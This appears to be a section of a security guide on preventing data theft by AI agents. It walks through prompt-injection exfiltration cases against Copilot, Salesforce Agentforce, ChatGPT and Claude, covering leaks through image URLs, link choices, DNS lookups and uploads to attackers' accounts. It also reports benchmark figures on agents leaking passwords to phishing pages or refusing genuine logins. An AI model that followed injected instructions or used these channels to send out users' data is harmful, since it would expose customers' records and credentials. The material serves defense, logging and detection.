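The application should fill in these fields from its labels and the actual tool call, because an injected instruction can also change an explanation written by the model. Kolluri and colleagues recommend showing labels and the data's origin for this reason, but they leave the design and testing of such prompts to future work.

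Automatic approval replaces the person with a classifier that judges each action. Claude Code's version, auto mode, became the default for new sessions on most plans on August 14, 2026. Anthropic reports that auto mode would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study. In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models running in auto mode.

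Having a person review everything in addition to the classifier adds little protection. If the two make mistakes independently, the share of dangerous commands that gets past both is 0.11 × 0.864, or about 9.5%, compared with 11% for the classifier alone. People might do better with a few detailed prompts a day, but the study didn't test that.

Later in August, Rehberger found an attack on auto mode that he says works 80% of the time. It gets Claude Code to run hostile code from a downloaded archive without giving the model any malicious instructions. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malware and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the cleanup command. Rehberger advises running unattended agents in an isolated environment with restricted network access and no credentials, and Willison agrees.

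A general classifier also lacks the company's own rules, such as which partner may see which customer's record. For the support agent, the application can use labels to allow replies that contain only the recipient's own data and block posts of customer records to outside channels. A person then reviews only refunds and unusual disclosures, with more time for each.

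## Checking recipients, links and network destinations

A label check can only protect data if the application knows who will receive it, and a message's address line doesn't always show this. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office tasks, could email the user's own inbox without asking for approval, and those emails could contain images from outside websites. As Willison (2026) explains, an injected instruction could make the agent put stolen data in an image's web address, and opening the message would then send that address to the attacker's server. The data could include OneDrive links that download a file without a sign-in, so the attacker could fetch the file.

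### Outbound channels that don't look like sending

At least four channels can carry data out of a session without a tool whose name mentions sending.

| Channel | How it carries data | Case |
|---|---|---|
| An image that loads automatically | The image's web address contains the data | EchoLeak, Superhuman |
| A link that the agent opens | The address contains the data, or the choice of address reveals it | ZombieAgent |
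| A domain-name lookup | The name that the computer looks up contains the data | SalesBleed |
| An upload to an approved service | The data goes into the attacker's account there | Claude Cowork |

A web address can end in almost any text, including private data, and OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request. The attacker's server can therefore log the data even if it has no image to return and responds with an error. When the image is in a chat window, the employee's browser makes the request, so it doesn't pass through a firewall around the agent's own server.

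Before connecting to a website, a computer looks up the site's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS). A server chosen by the domain's owner usually answers the lookup. If an injected instruction puts a customer's surname at the front of the attacker's domain name, that server can record the surname even when a firewall blocks the connection.

An upload to the wrong account on an approved service is hard to spot because the traffic still goes to a company that the agent is supposed to contact.

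### Microsoft 365 Copilot and trusted Microsoft addresses

Many products try to control images with a content security policy, a list of the sites from which the browser may load a page's material. EchoLeak, a 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, got past such a list. The attack was "zero-click", meaning the victim didn't have to open or click anything. Ravia (2025) disclosed it for the research group Aim Labs in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*.

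The attacker sent a crafted email that entered Copilot's context and led it to put sensitive content in an image address. According to the security company Zenity, the address used a trusted Microsoft domain, so the policy allowed it and the user's software requested the image automatically. Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* records that Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and that Microsoft later fixed it.

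Varonis, another security company, later found a similar route and called it SearchLeak. The victim clicked a genuine microsoft.com link that contained an instruction for Copilot. Copilot searched the victim's mail, calendar and files, and its answer included an image. The Cloud Security Alliance explains that the browser requested the image before Copilot's filter had cleaned the answer. The image's address belonged to Bing's image search, which was on the allowed list. The policy checked only that first destination, so it did not stop Bing's server from then contacting the attacker's address.

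On December 3, 2026, the team behind EchoLeak, now at the network security company Cato Networks, published three more zero-click attacks. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. The malicious email can sit unread until the user asks Copilot a question and Copilot retrieves the email. One attack again used an image and Bing, according to Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026). The others used a link to a saved file and code that Copilot ran. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) adds that Microsoft's documentation described a block on outbound traffic from the sandbox, the isolated environment where code runs, but the block failed.

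Microsoft patched the three attacks on September 17, November 11 and November 15. Cato knows of no affected customers, but *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Cato's conclusion that "too little progress has been made." Cato sells AI security products, so it has a commercial reason to be pessimistic. Even so, Microsoft has closed individual routes for over a year and researchers have kept finding others, at least two of them through Bing. A company that uses Copilot can't edit Microsoft's list, so its main protection is to limit which mail and files Copilot can search.

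### Attackers' accounts on approved services

Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant, allowed images from `docs.google.com`. That domain also hosts Google Forms, where anyone can create a form and read the answers. In January 2026, researchers showed that a hostile email could take over the assistant when the user asked for a summary of recent mail. The assistant then submitted content from dozens of other emails, some of them financial, legal or medical, to the attacker's form.

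Google Forms accepts answers through the kind of request that a browser uses to load a picture, so Superhuman's assistant could leak data without pressing "submit". A rule allowing only requests that read data would not have stopped the leak, because the request looked like one. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed the flaw.

By default, Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can send outbound traffic only to a list of domains. PromptArmor found that the list included Anthropic's API, which accepts file uploads from any customer. Its test attack gave the agent a valid API key from the attacker's Anthropic account and got it to upload the user's files to that account through the allowed domain. A company that uses Cowork can test for this by asking the agent to upload a harmless file with a key from a second Anthropic account.

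The Antigravity attack relied on a simpler mistake. The browser tool's default list of allowed sites included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and see what is sent to it. Antigravity blocked Gemini from opening files that a project had excluded from version control, but Gemini read the credentials file with a shell command instead. When Willison described the attack in November 2025, Google listed data theft through the browser agent as a known issue it was working to fix.

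### Salesforce Agentforce

Salesforce's Agentforce agents work with customer records, some of which come from public web forms. In 2025, the security company Noma put an injected instruction in one of these forms. When an employee later asked the agent about the record, the agent put customers' email addresses in an image URL. Salesforce's content security policy still allowed a domain whose registration had expired, and Noma's researchers bought it for $5, according to BeyondMachines.

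Salesforce corrected the list and, on September 8, 2025, began enforcing "Trusted URLs", a control that stops its agents from sending output to addresses a customer hasn't approved. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025), Salesforce called this "a crucial defense-in-depth control" for cases where an injection has already succeeded.

A year later, Zenity got around the new control through the same kind of web form. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes the attack, called SalesBleed. An attacker submitted a form containing hidden instructions. When the agent processed the record as part of its normal work, it looked up company names and deal sizes and leaked them through DNS, bypassing the software that removes untrusted links. The attacker needed no Salesforce account, and no employee had to click anything.

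The agent's query tool could also have read contacts and other account records. *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026), a Japanese report on the research, adds that the same weakness let an attacker post phishing messages to Slack through Agentforce. Zenity reported the problem in June 2026, and Salesforce finished fixing it on August 18.

Trusted URLs was a reasonable response to the expired domain because it gave customers control of the list. But a list of web addresses restricts only the traffic that software checks against it. DNS needs its own restriction, which a company should test separately.

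### ZombieAgent and the limits of fixed links

In the ShadowLeak attack, ChatGPT added names and addresses from an inbox to an attacker's link. OpenAI then stopped ChatGPT from changing links, so it could open them only exactly as supplied.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a way around the rule. The attacker's email supplied a set of complete URLs, each standing for one character. ChatGPT opened them unchanged, in an order that spelled out the stolen text. It did this from OpenAI's servers, before the user saw any answer.

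The attack could also persist across chats. OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT from using its memory after using a connector in the same chat, but ChatGPT could still use a connector after using its memory. A malicious file that the user shared could therefore plant an instruction in memory, and in later chats ChatGPT would read that instruction and then fetch the attacker's email. In another version, ChatGPT leaked email addresses from the inbox, and the attacker's server sent the same message to each address.

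Radware reported the flaws on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on December 16. ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the address is in a well-known public index or the user supplied it, according to Briefly's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*.

Anthropic fixed nearly the same flaw seven months later. Claude's chat assistant could fetch addresses the user had typed, addresses its search tool had returned, and links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site that got Claude to spell out the user's name, home city and employer by following nested links, one letter at a time. The site showed these pages only to Claude, so an ordinary visitor would have seen nothing odd. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and by mid-July 2026 it had stopped Claude from following links inside fetched pages.

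Both attacks work because choosing an address also reveals information. If an agent opens *k* pages from a set of *N*, its choices can carry about

*k* × log₂ *N* bits.

If an attacker sets up 37 addresses, one for each letter, each digit and a space, the agent's choice of which to open can reveal one character of private data (about 5.2 bits). Checking that every address is public doesn't prevent this if the attacker's pages are public too. An application can reduce the leak by limiting how many pages an agent may open on an unfamiliar site after reading private data. Three visits would reveal three characters, which is little use for stealing an email but might be enough to reveal a yes-or-no fact about someone's health.

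### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer

OpenAI considered a list of trusted domains but rejected it. Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Deploys Web Index Defense Against AI Agent Data Theft* gives two reasons: a trusted site can redirect the agent to a hostile one, and a strict list produces so many warnings that users learn to click through them. OpenAI instead built an index of public web pages, using a crawler that has no access to users' conversations. If an exact address is in the index, ChatGPT can load it automatically. An address containing a customer's surname and complaint almost certainly won't be in the index.

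For other links, the user may see a warning that the address could include information from the conversation. Gend's *AI agent link safety* notes that the user can still open the link. OpenAI's wider system, Safe Url, tries to detect when an agent is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation or blocks the request. Safe Url covers page visits in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, and both searches and page visits in deep research. Apps inside ChatGPT run in a sandbox that asks for consent when it detects unexpected communication.

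| Vendor | Control | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opens public addresses automatically and warns about or blocks others | The user can override a warning, and a choice among public pages can still carry data |
| Anthropic | Claude's chat fetches only addresses the user typed or its search returned; developers can set a list of domains for the fetch tool | An approved domain may host an attacker's account |
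| Google | Antigravity's browser tool has a default list of domains | The November 2025 list included a site that logs requests for anyone |

As Willison noted when Anthropic's fetch tool appeared in September 2025, it accepted any address in a user message, and many developers' applications paste outside text, such as a customer's ticket, into that message. The tool then treats an address written by a stranger as one the user supplied. The support agent's application should therefore keep tickets out of the user message and record separately which addresses an employee typed.

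### Network rules for the support agent

OpenAI's objections to domain lists apply to an assistant that must browse the whole web. The support agent needs only four services, so its company can block all network access by default and allow a few routes. The rule for each route should specify an account and an operation as well as a domain.

| Destination | Account | Permitted operations |
|---|---|---|
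| Team chat | The company's workspace | Read support channels and post to the channel for the current ticket |
| Payment service | The company's account | Look up payments and request refunds |
| Customer database | The support role | Read the current customer's rows |
| Code host | The company's organisation | Read one repository |
| Everything else | None | None, including domain-name lookups |

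A credential broker can enforce the account column by removing any key the agent puts in a request and adding the company's own. In the Cowork attack, the stolen files would then have gone to the company's Anthropic account instead of the attacker's. This works only if all traffic passes through the broker and the broker can read encrypted requests. Reading them makes the broker a more sensitive system and can break some programs. The broker should also do the domain-name lookups, and only for names on the list. If it follows redirects, it has to check each new destination.

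Even if the agent's network is blocked, data can leak through the screen where an employee reads its answers. The application should show an image as plain text unless it comes from the company's own store of ticket attachments. Loading outside images through a trusted server doesn't solve the problem, because that server would pass the attacker's address along, as Bing did. Link previews need the same treatment, because many chat services fetch a posted link to show its title and picture, so a message can leak data before anyone clicks.

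These rules prevent or delay some legitimate work. An employee can't ask the agent to check whether a delivery company's website is down, and a customer's screenshot won't appear until the company has stored a copy. For occasional research, the company can offer a separate session with web access and no customer data.

### Agents that log in to websites

An agent that uses a browser to pay bills or manage accounts can't always be limited to four fixed destinations, so it may have to decide whether a login page is genuine before entering a password. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models make that decision.

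The researchers invented 15 services, including banks, clinics and shops, and gave the agents made-up passwords and personal details. The phishing pages each had a genuine counterpart, and they used eight kinds of deception, such as a misspelled domain, a bare numerical address or a certificate warning. In 512 scenarios, the user gave the agent a link and told it to log in. In the other 256, the user only asked it to sort an inbox that contained a phishing or genuine message.

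A leak means the agent submitted account details to the wrong destination, and a false refusal means it submitted nothing to a genuine page. The figures are averages over three runs, and the Llama figures marked "about" are averages of the study's more detailed results.

| Model | Told to log in: leaks | Told to log in: false refusals | Sorting an inbox: leaks | Sorting an inbox: false refusals |
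|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.9% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.2% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.6% | 0.1% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.8% | 12.5% | 14.1% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.9% | 9.4% | 20.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.5% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 44.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.7% | about 13% | about 41% | about 45% |

All seven models leaked in both settings, even when nobody had asked them to log in anywhere. They leaked less while sorting an inbox, but they also ignored many more genuine requests. Opus 4.8 changed most, with its leak rate falling from 31.2% to 1.8% and its false refusal rate rising from 6.6% to 88.3%.

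"False refusal" is a harsh name for some of that behaviour. A user who asks an assistant to sort the inbox may not want it to enter bank details in response to an email, even a genuine one. In a later part of the study, Opus 4.8 flagged the problem in 722 of 768 phishing cases, which is what many companies would want. The refusals are a drawback only where the company expects the agent to finish such tasks alone.

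Many of the leaks came from one kind of deceptive page, which had the correct domain name but used an unencrypted connection that lets anyone on the network path read the password. When told to log in, the models leaked in 81% to 94% of these cases. Excluding these cases, the leak rate would be about 23% for Opus 4.8 and 10% for Sonnet 5. The fictional services may also have made the test harder than real use, because a model couldn't know their official addresses from training.

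Ahmed and colleagues then supplied the official domains and told the agents to compare them before entering a password. These are the results when the user told the agent to log in:

| Model | Leaks, no guidance | Leaks, with domains | False refusals, no guidance | False refusals, with domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.2% | 12.5% | 25.5% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.9% | 12.0% | 18.8% | 0.0% |
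| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64.1% | 25.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.9% | 22.4% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 83.3% | 20.3% | 14.1% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.5% | 54.7% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 71.9% | 5.2% | 15.6% |

Five of the seven models improved on both measures. General advice to act safely helped much less, and Opus 4.8 leaked slightly more with it (53.6%). Asking the agent to be suspicious of a link mostly replaced leaks with false refusals. GPT-5-mini's leaks fell from 59.9% to 9.4%, but its false refusals rose from zero to 46.9%.

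The two Claude models still leaked data in close to one case in eight, which is also the share of phishing pages with an unencrypted connection. Those pages probably caused nearly all of the leaks, because the agents compared the domain name and ignored the rest of the address. Software can check the whole address without a model. If the broker enters a password only on an encrypted page whose domain exactly matches the stored one, the agent won't give the password away even if it misjudges the page. The check has to cover every form, because agents that submitted a password to a phishing page then filled in identity and financial details on the next page.

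An agent that refuses a phishing page may still fail to finish the real task, such as paying a bill. Ahmed and colleagues tested agents with phishing emails about genuine tasks that the agent could complete by ignoring the link and logging in at a trusted address. GPT-5-mini logged in at the trusted address most often, in 27.7% of 672 cases, but it leaked in another 10.4%. Opus 4.8 never leaked, but it didn't complete the login in any case. Five models did better when the account record contained the full login address than when they had to find the domain in an older email. GPT-5-mini's rate of trusted logins was 38.1% with the full address and 17.3% when it had to find the domain. A company that lets an agent log in should therefore store the full address beside each password.

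## Recording agent actions and detecting leaks

Some leaks will get past the controls described so far, and the company will then need a record of each tool call to work out what the agent sent, to whom, and at whose request. The application and the credential broker should write this record rather than the model, because an injected instruction can distort the model's output.

### What to record for each tool call

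Suppose Ana Ruiz reports that the company charged her $40 twice. Sam Lee, a support worker, asks the agent to deal with her ticket, and the agent requests a refund. The record of that single call could look like this:

| Field | Sample value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | December 1, 2026, 10:06:41 UTC | When did it happen? |
| Request ID | `req-5510`, call 3 | Which other calls belong to the same request? |
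| User | Sam Lee, support | Who asked? |
| Agent | Support agent, configuration 14 | Which model and instructions were in use? |
| Connector and tool | Payment connector 3.2, `create_refund` | Which software made the call? |
| Token | Key `pay-07`: reads payments, writes refunds | What could the call have done? |
| Arguments | $40, payment `h:9c41`, ticket 4821 | What did the agent ask for? |
| Data labels | Confidential, Outside | Could a stranger's text have influenced the call? |
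| Recipient | Payment service, company account | Where did the data go? |
| Policy decision | Rule 6: refunds need approval | Why did the application allow it? |
| Approver | Dana Osei, 10:06:38 | Who agreed? |
| Result | Success, refund `rf-2093` | What changed? |

The token field contains a name for the key, never the key itself. The log includes the connector's version because the connector's tools may have changed since someone approved them. The refund number comes from the payment service, so an investigator can look up the same event in that service's log, which an intruder in the company's systems can't edit.

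The application should also record calls it refuses. A blocked post to an outside channel may be the first sign that a ticket contains an injected instruction.

### From a customer's message to a refund

A week later, the finance team notices that Ana received two refunds, although the company had overcharged her only once. An investigator searches for her ticket number, finds `req-5510`, and lists every call with that ID.

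| Call | Time | Action | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:04:10 | Read ticket 4821 | Allowed, read-only | Ticket text |
| 2 | 10:04:12 | Look up Ana's payments | Allowed, read-only | Two charges of $40 |
| 3 | 10:06:41 | Refund the second charge | Approved by Dana Osei | `rf-2093` |
| 4 | 10:07:30 | Refund the first charge | Approved by Dana Osei | `rf-2094` |
| 5 | 10:07:34 | Reply to Ana | Allowed, her own data only | Sent |

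The trust label is Outside from call 1 onwards, so Ana's text could have influenced both refunds. The investigator opens the ticket and finds a last line asking the company to return both payments, citing a phone promise that nobody had made. Dana approved call 4 from a prompt that showed the payment and the amount but not the refund she had approved less than a minute earlier. The company can now add earlier refunds to that prompt.

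The records show the order of events, but they don't prove that the last line caused the second refund. The model could have refunded both charges by mistake. Running the ticket several times in a test account, with and without that line, would give better evidence.

Claude Cowork links events in much the same way. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, an attribute called `prompt.id` connects everything Claude did in response to one user prompt. Cowork also numbers the events in a session, but the numbering restarts when an idle session resumes, so an investigator who relies on it can get the order wrong. Anthropic advises sorting by time first and using the numbers only for events with the same timestamp.

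### Why shared accounts break the trail

Suppose the support agent, a nightly billing script and three engineers all use the same payment key. The payment service attributes every refund to that key. If the agent's application has no record of a refund, an investigator can't tell whether the script, an engineer or a thief made it.

If the agent has its own key, `pay-07`, every refund made with that key should have a matching record in the application. A refund without one means that someone else is using the key or that the recording has failed. The company can compare the two logs automatically every hour.

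The payment service still has no way to identify the employee who made the request. If the service accepts a note or reference with each refund, the broker should put the request ID there. MCP's ban on forwarding tokens also helps keep the audit trail clear.

The application's records can also lack the employee's name. Cowork normally includes the user's email address in every event. In what Anthropic calls third-party deployments, the address is absent, and a separate setting controls whether events identify the user. A company should check that setting before it needs the records.

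### When the log is the leak

A full record of the agent's work contains customers' complaints, payment details and any secret that passed through a tool. The attacker who broke into Cursor found credentials in stored records of coding agents' sessions.

A security log can collect data it shouldn't have. In November 2026, the Chinese AI company MiniMax said that its security monitoring had copied web addresses from some customers' requests into its logs and automatically opened some of those addresses. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that some of the requests were sent under Zero Data Retention (ZDR), an arrangement in which the provider doesn't routinely store prompts or responses.

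MiniMax deleted the web addresses and says it found no other sign that prompts or responses had reached third parties. But some addresses open a file without a sign-in, so storing one can be as risky as storing a password. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told users of three of those models to treat any secret they had sent as exposed.

Redacting sensitive data before the application writes the record is safest, because later deletion may miss backups and other copies. Detectors will miss some sensitive values, so the application should also leave out whole fields that an investigator is unlikely to need, such as the text of every tool result.

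By default, Cowork currently exports only metadata, such as times and whether tools succeeded or failed, without the text of prompts. However, it exports API error messages whatever the content setting, and Anthropic warns that such a message "can sometimes repeat part of the request that caused it". Cowork also always exports the paths of folders that users connect, and a folder's name might identify a client or reveal a planned layoff. A company using Cowork can store an error code in place of each error message and keep the original separately for a few days.

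An investigator often needs to know whether two records concern the same payment, without needing the payment number. A hash function turns a value into a fixed-length code that nobody can directly reverse. An ordinary hash is weak protection for short values, though. There are at most 10¹⁰ ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer that hashes 100 million a second can try them all in 100 seconds and find the match. A keyed hash adds a secret key *k* to the calculation:

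*h* = HMAC(*k*, *x*),

where *x* is the value and HMAC is a standard method for combining the two. The same payment number always gives the same code, such as `h:9c41` in the sample record, but a thief without *k* can't test guesses. The company should keep *k* away from the log. This works poorly for a field with few possible values, such as "has a medical need: yes or no", because the more common code is easy to guess.

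The agent should be able to add to the log but not read or change it. Otherwise, an injected instruction could lead it to leak old conversations or delete the evidence. For Cowork sessions in the cloud, the server that collects the events must be reachable from the public internet, so Anthropic recommends giving the sender a credential that can only send events.

Different parts of the record can have different readers and retention periods. The periods below are examples, and a company's legal duties may require others.

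| Part of the record | Who can read it | Kept for |
|---|---|---|
| Fields in the sample record, with hashes | Security team | 12 months |
| Redacted prompts and tool results | Two named investigators | 90 days |
| Original error messages | The engineer on duty | 7 days |

Companies can learn about a leak months after it happens, which is a reason to keep limited records for twelve months, even though that is a long time. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies that run AI models, lists those companies' security notices in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). The list, published on November 22, includes a notice from Together about prompts that leaked in June and July. A customer that learned of this leak in late November and kept records for only 90 days could no longer tell what it had sent in those months.

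### What the platforms record

On the Team and Enterprise plans, Cowork can send its events to a company's monitoring system through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such records, once an administrator enters a destination. The events record every tool call and whether the user approved it, the user rejected it or an existing permission allowed it. In auto mode, they also distinguish calls the classifier blocked from calls Cowork refused because the classifier failed to reach a decision. Repeated classifier failures would suggest a fault rather than an attack.

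By default, current versions of the desktop app leave prompts, responses and tool inputs out of the records they send. Some older versions include all this content unless a setting forbids it, so a company running both may be storing some employees' prompts unintentionally. Anthropic lists the names of a connector's server and tool among the details that an administrator has to turn on, so companies should also check whether their default records identify the connector.

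The second source is Anthropic's Compliance API, which a company's security tools can use to retrieve records. It used to cover Claude chats but not Cowork or Claude Code. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a beta for Enterprise customers that adds transcripts of sessions in both products, including the content of tool calls, though several exclusions remain.

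| Source | What it provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cowork events | Tool calls, approvals and errors, with content if an administrator turns it on | Content from scheduled cloud tasks and sessions started on the web or a phone; all sessions in the desktop app's Code tab |
| Compliance API for Claude Enterprise | Chats, files and projects; Cowork and Claude Code transcripts in beta | Claude Code on the web, through the Claude Platform, or on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud |
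| Compliance API for the Claude Platform | Administrative events, such as new API keys, and file downloads | Prompts and responses |

A company that uses Cowork needs both the transcripts and the events. The transcripts fill in the content missing from web and phone sessions, but Anthropic doesn't list approvals among their contents, so the company still needs the events to see who approved a call. It will probably have to add token scopes and data labels from its own broker.

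The last row matters most for the support agent if the company built it on the Claude Platform, Anthropic's service for developers. The Compliance API would show that someone created an API key, but not what the agent read or wrote. A company that runs its own agent application has to record that activity itself.

Microsoft Purview, a compliance product that already covers Microsoft's Copilot, can also import Claude's activity feed and chats, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations*. A company that uses both assistants can search the records from both together. The description doesn't mention Cowork transcripts, so a buyer should ask whether they are included.

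For agents from OpenAI, Microsoft or Google, an administrator can check log coverage with one test session in which the agent reads a file, changes a record and attempts something the policy forbids. The exported log should then contain all three actions, the employee's name and any approval. The administrator should repeat the test in a browser, on a phone and as a scheduled task, because Anthropic's coverage differs across these three.

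### Unusual volume, recipients and sequences

Good records also let operators notice a leak while it is happening. If the support agent normally reads one to five customer records per ticket, the system should automatically pause a session that reads sixty. A volume rule won't catch a small leak, such as the single salary in the GitHub case.

An attacker can also spread requests across many false names. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the security researcher hrbrmstr (2026) describes a thief whose script used between 43 and 473 false browser and crawler names in each run. A rule that counted requests per name would have counted few for each, so the company should also count by user, token, session and network address.

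A new recipient is easier to detect. The application can raise an alert the first time the agent sends anything to a particular channel, domain or account, and prioritize alerts about Confidential or Restricted data. New customers and suppliers will cause false alarms, but each should cause only one.

A sequence of calls can be suspicious even when each call is normal, as in the GitHub case. The support company could write a rule to detect the same pattern, in which the agent reads outside text, then reads a private record unrelated to the ticket, then sends something out. The rule would need exceptions for work such as investigating an outage that affects many customers.

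As with secret detectors, most alarms from all three methods will be false.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a working key or password that gives access to nothing valuable and raises an alarm when someone uses it. Security engineers also call it a canary or honeytoken. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so a single alarm is much stronger evidence of a leak than an unusual number of database queries.

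In August 2026, hrbrmstr and Glenn Thorpe put decoy keys for Amazon's cloud on honeypots, which are computers set up to attract attackers. Over six days, a thief used six machines rented from Google's cloud to take 53 of the keys. The thief's script searched for files where developers keep AI keys, including Claude's settings and Cursor's connector configuration. On August 29, it took seventeen sets of credentials, and within ten seconds someone was trying them on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models.

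In the last theft, a machine that had never contacted the honeypots tried to use the key. The honeypots' own logs would have missed that machine, but the decoy revealed its address. The ten-second delay also means a daily review of alarms is far too slow.

The company in the running example could place decoys like this:

| Place | Decoy | Likely meaning of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Private repository | Cloud key in an old configuration file | Someone copied the repository |
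| Customer database | Invented customer with an email address the company watches | Someone took the customer list and wrote to it |
| Agent's context | Cloud key used with one AI provider only | Someone read the agent's prompts |
| Log store | A different cloud key | Someone read the logs |

Each decoy has to be used in only one place, so that an alarm shows where the leak came from. For build systems, the security newsletter tl;dr sec lists a free tool from the decoy maker Tracebit that adds fake Amazon credentials to automated jobs on GitHub.

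Some alarms will have innocent causes. A secret scanner that checks keys with their issuer will set off every decoy it finds, so the company has to exclude the decoys from those checks. A coding agent might also try a key it comes across, as the agent in the PocketOS case did with a real token. That alarm wouldn't mean theft, but the company would still want to know about it.

Decoys miss a thief who reads private data and never tries a key. Silence from them is therefore weak evidence that nothing has leaked.

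### The Dragos test

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) is Dragos's own account of its test with decoys in nearly two million prompts. A team led by HD Moore, the company's chief research officer, sent the prompts from July to November 2026. When someone used a decoy key or opened a decoy address, the team could identify the prompt it came from.

The decoys exposed break-ins at three companies that host AI models. The earliest dated from mid-July, and none of the three companies knew until Dragos told them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that in the largest case the attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including about two hundred Amazon keys. They tested some of the keys within hours, looked for more credentials and tried to add their own users. The stolen keys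 eventually appeared in tens of thousands of requests to Amazon.

The providers were handling real customers' requests at the same time, so Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those as well. In the other two break-ins, the stolen requests included some marked zero data retention (ZDR). That setting limits what a provider keeps, but an intruder can still copy a request while the provider is processing it.

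Other leaks happened without a break-in. On one marketplace, where the cheapest seller handles each request, sellers could turn on logging and read customers' prompts. The sellers Dragos traced seemed to be individuals on home internet connections, who tried to log in to the team's test servers by hand. Dragos also found that a Chinese AI lab's systems had opened the addresses in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and in about two-thirds of those marked ZDR (zero data retention) or "no data collection".

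An opened address is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than a used key. MiniMax's security system opened addresses automatically, and Dragos recorded large US providers doing so too. There is no such innocent explanation for trying to log in with a key from a stranger's prompt. An opened address still shows that a system kept part of the prompt after answering it, which matters to a customer who asked for nothing to be kept.

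The test doesn't give the share of providers that leak, because Dragos named none of the three and the number of prompts is a poor guide to the number of companies. OpenRouter removed three providers in response to the findings. It hasn't named them, and they may not be the same three. It also withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints (a provider's connection points for particular models), some only as a precaution. It said the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself, and it is adapting the method to test its providers continually.

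A company can run a small version by putting a different decoy in the prompts it sends through each provider. If it uses a service like OpenRouter, it should also specify which provider handles each request. Otherwise an alarm will show that someone read a prompt, but not at which provider.

### Monitoring the model's internal activity

Decoys raise an alarm after a credential has leaked. In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, a June 2026 paper, Chauhan and Revankar tried to detect the theft before the model writes its first word. Their prototype combines decoys with a monitor of the model's internal activity and a running score to detect slow leaks.

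As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers. A token's numbers can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. If a password comes before a hostile request, the numbers at the password can't reflect that request. The monitor therefore reads the numbers at the end of the prompt, where the model has already processed both. It uses the last quarter of the layers and measures how far each differs from its usual state on 500 harmless prompts:

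*D* = √( Σ (*zⱼ* − *μⱼ*)² / (*σⱼ*² + *λ*) ).

Here *zⱼ* is one of the numbers, *μⱼ* and *σⱼ*² are its average and variance on the harmless prompts, and *λ* is a small constant that prevents division by nearly zero. A small neural network turns the distances from all these layers into a decision about whether to raise an alarm.

On Qwen-7B, a small open model, the monitor gave an attack a higher score than a harmless prompt 99.8% of the time. Searching the model's output for the exact credential did so 73% of the time. The difference was largest when the attack included an instruction to encode the credential, because encoding changed the text while the internal signs of access remained. In a broader test on prompts from public injection benchmarks, the parts performed as follows.

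| Setup | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Search the output for decoys | 30% | 0% |
| Prototype without the internal monitor | 71% | 0.8% |
| Internal monitor alone | 88% | 1.5% |
| Full prototype | 94% | 1.8% |

These are good results for a prototype, but 1.8% would still mean 1,800 false alarms in 100,000 harmless requests. The monitor also needs access to the model's internals, which a company using Claude or GPT through an API doesn't have. Chauhan and Revankar tested the monitor only on open models with up to 8 billion parameters, and they haven't shown that a monitor trained on one model works on another.

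The decoys are useful with any model. If an attacker can see *m* real credentials and *k* decoys, can't tell them apart and takes one at random, the chance of an alarm is

*k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − *β*),

where *β* is the chance that the detector misses a leaked decoy. With one real key, four decoys and a 1% miss rate, this is about 79%. With a credential broker, every credential the attacker can see is a decoy, and the chance rises to 99%. The prototype works in a similar way, giving the real credentials to the software that runs the tools. The formula fails if a clue, such as a comment beside the real key, lets the attacker recognise it.

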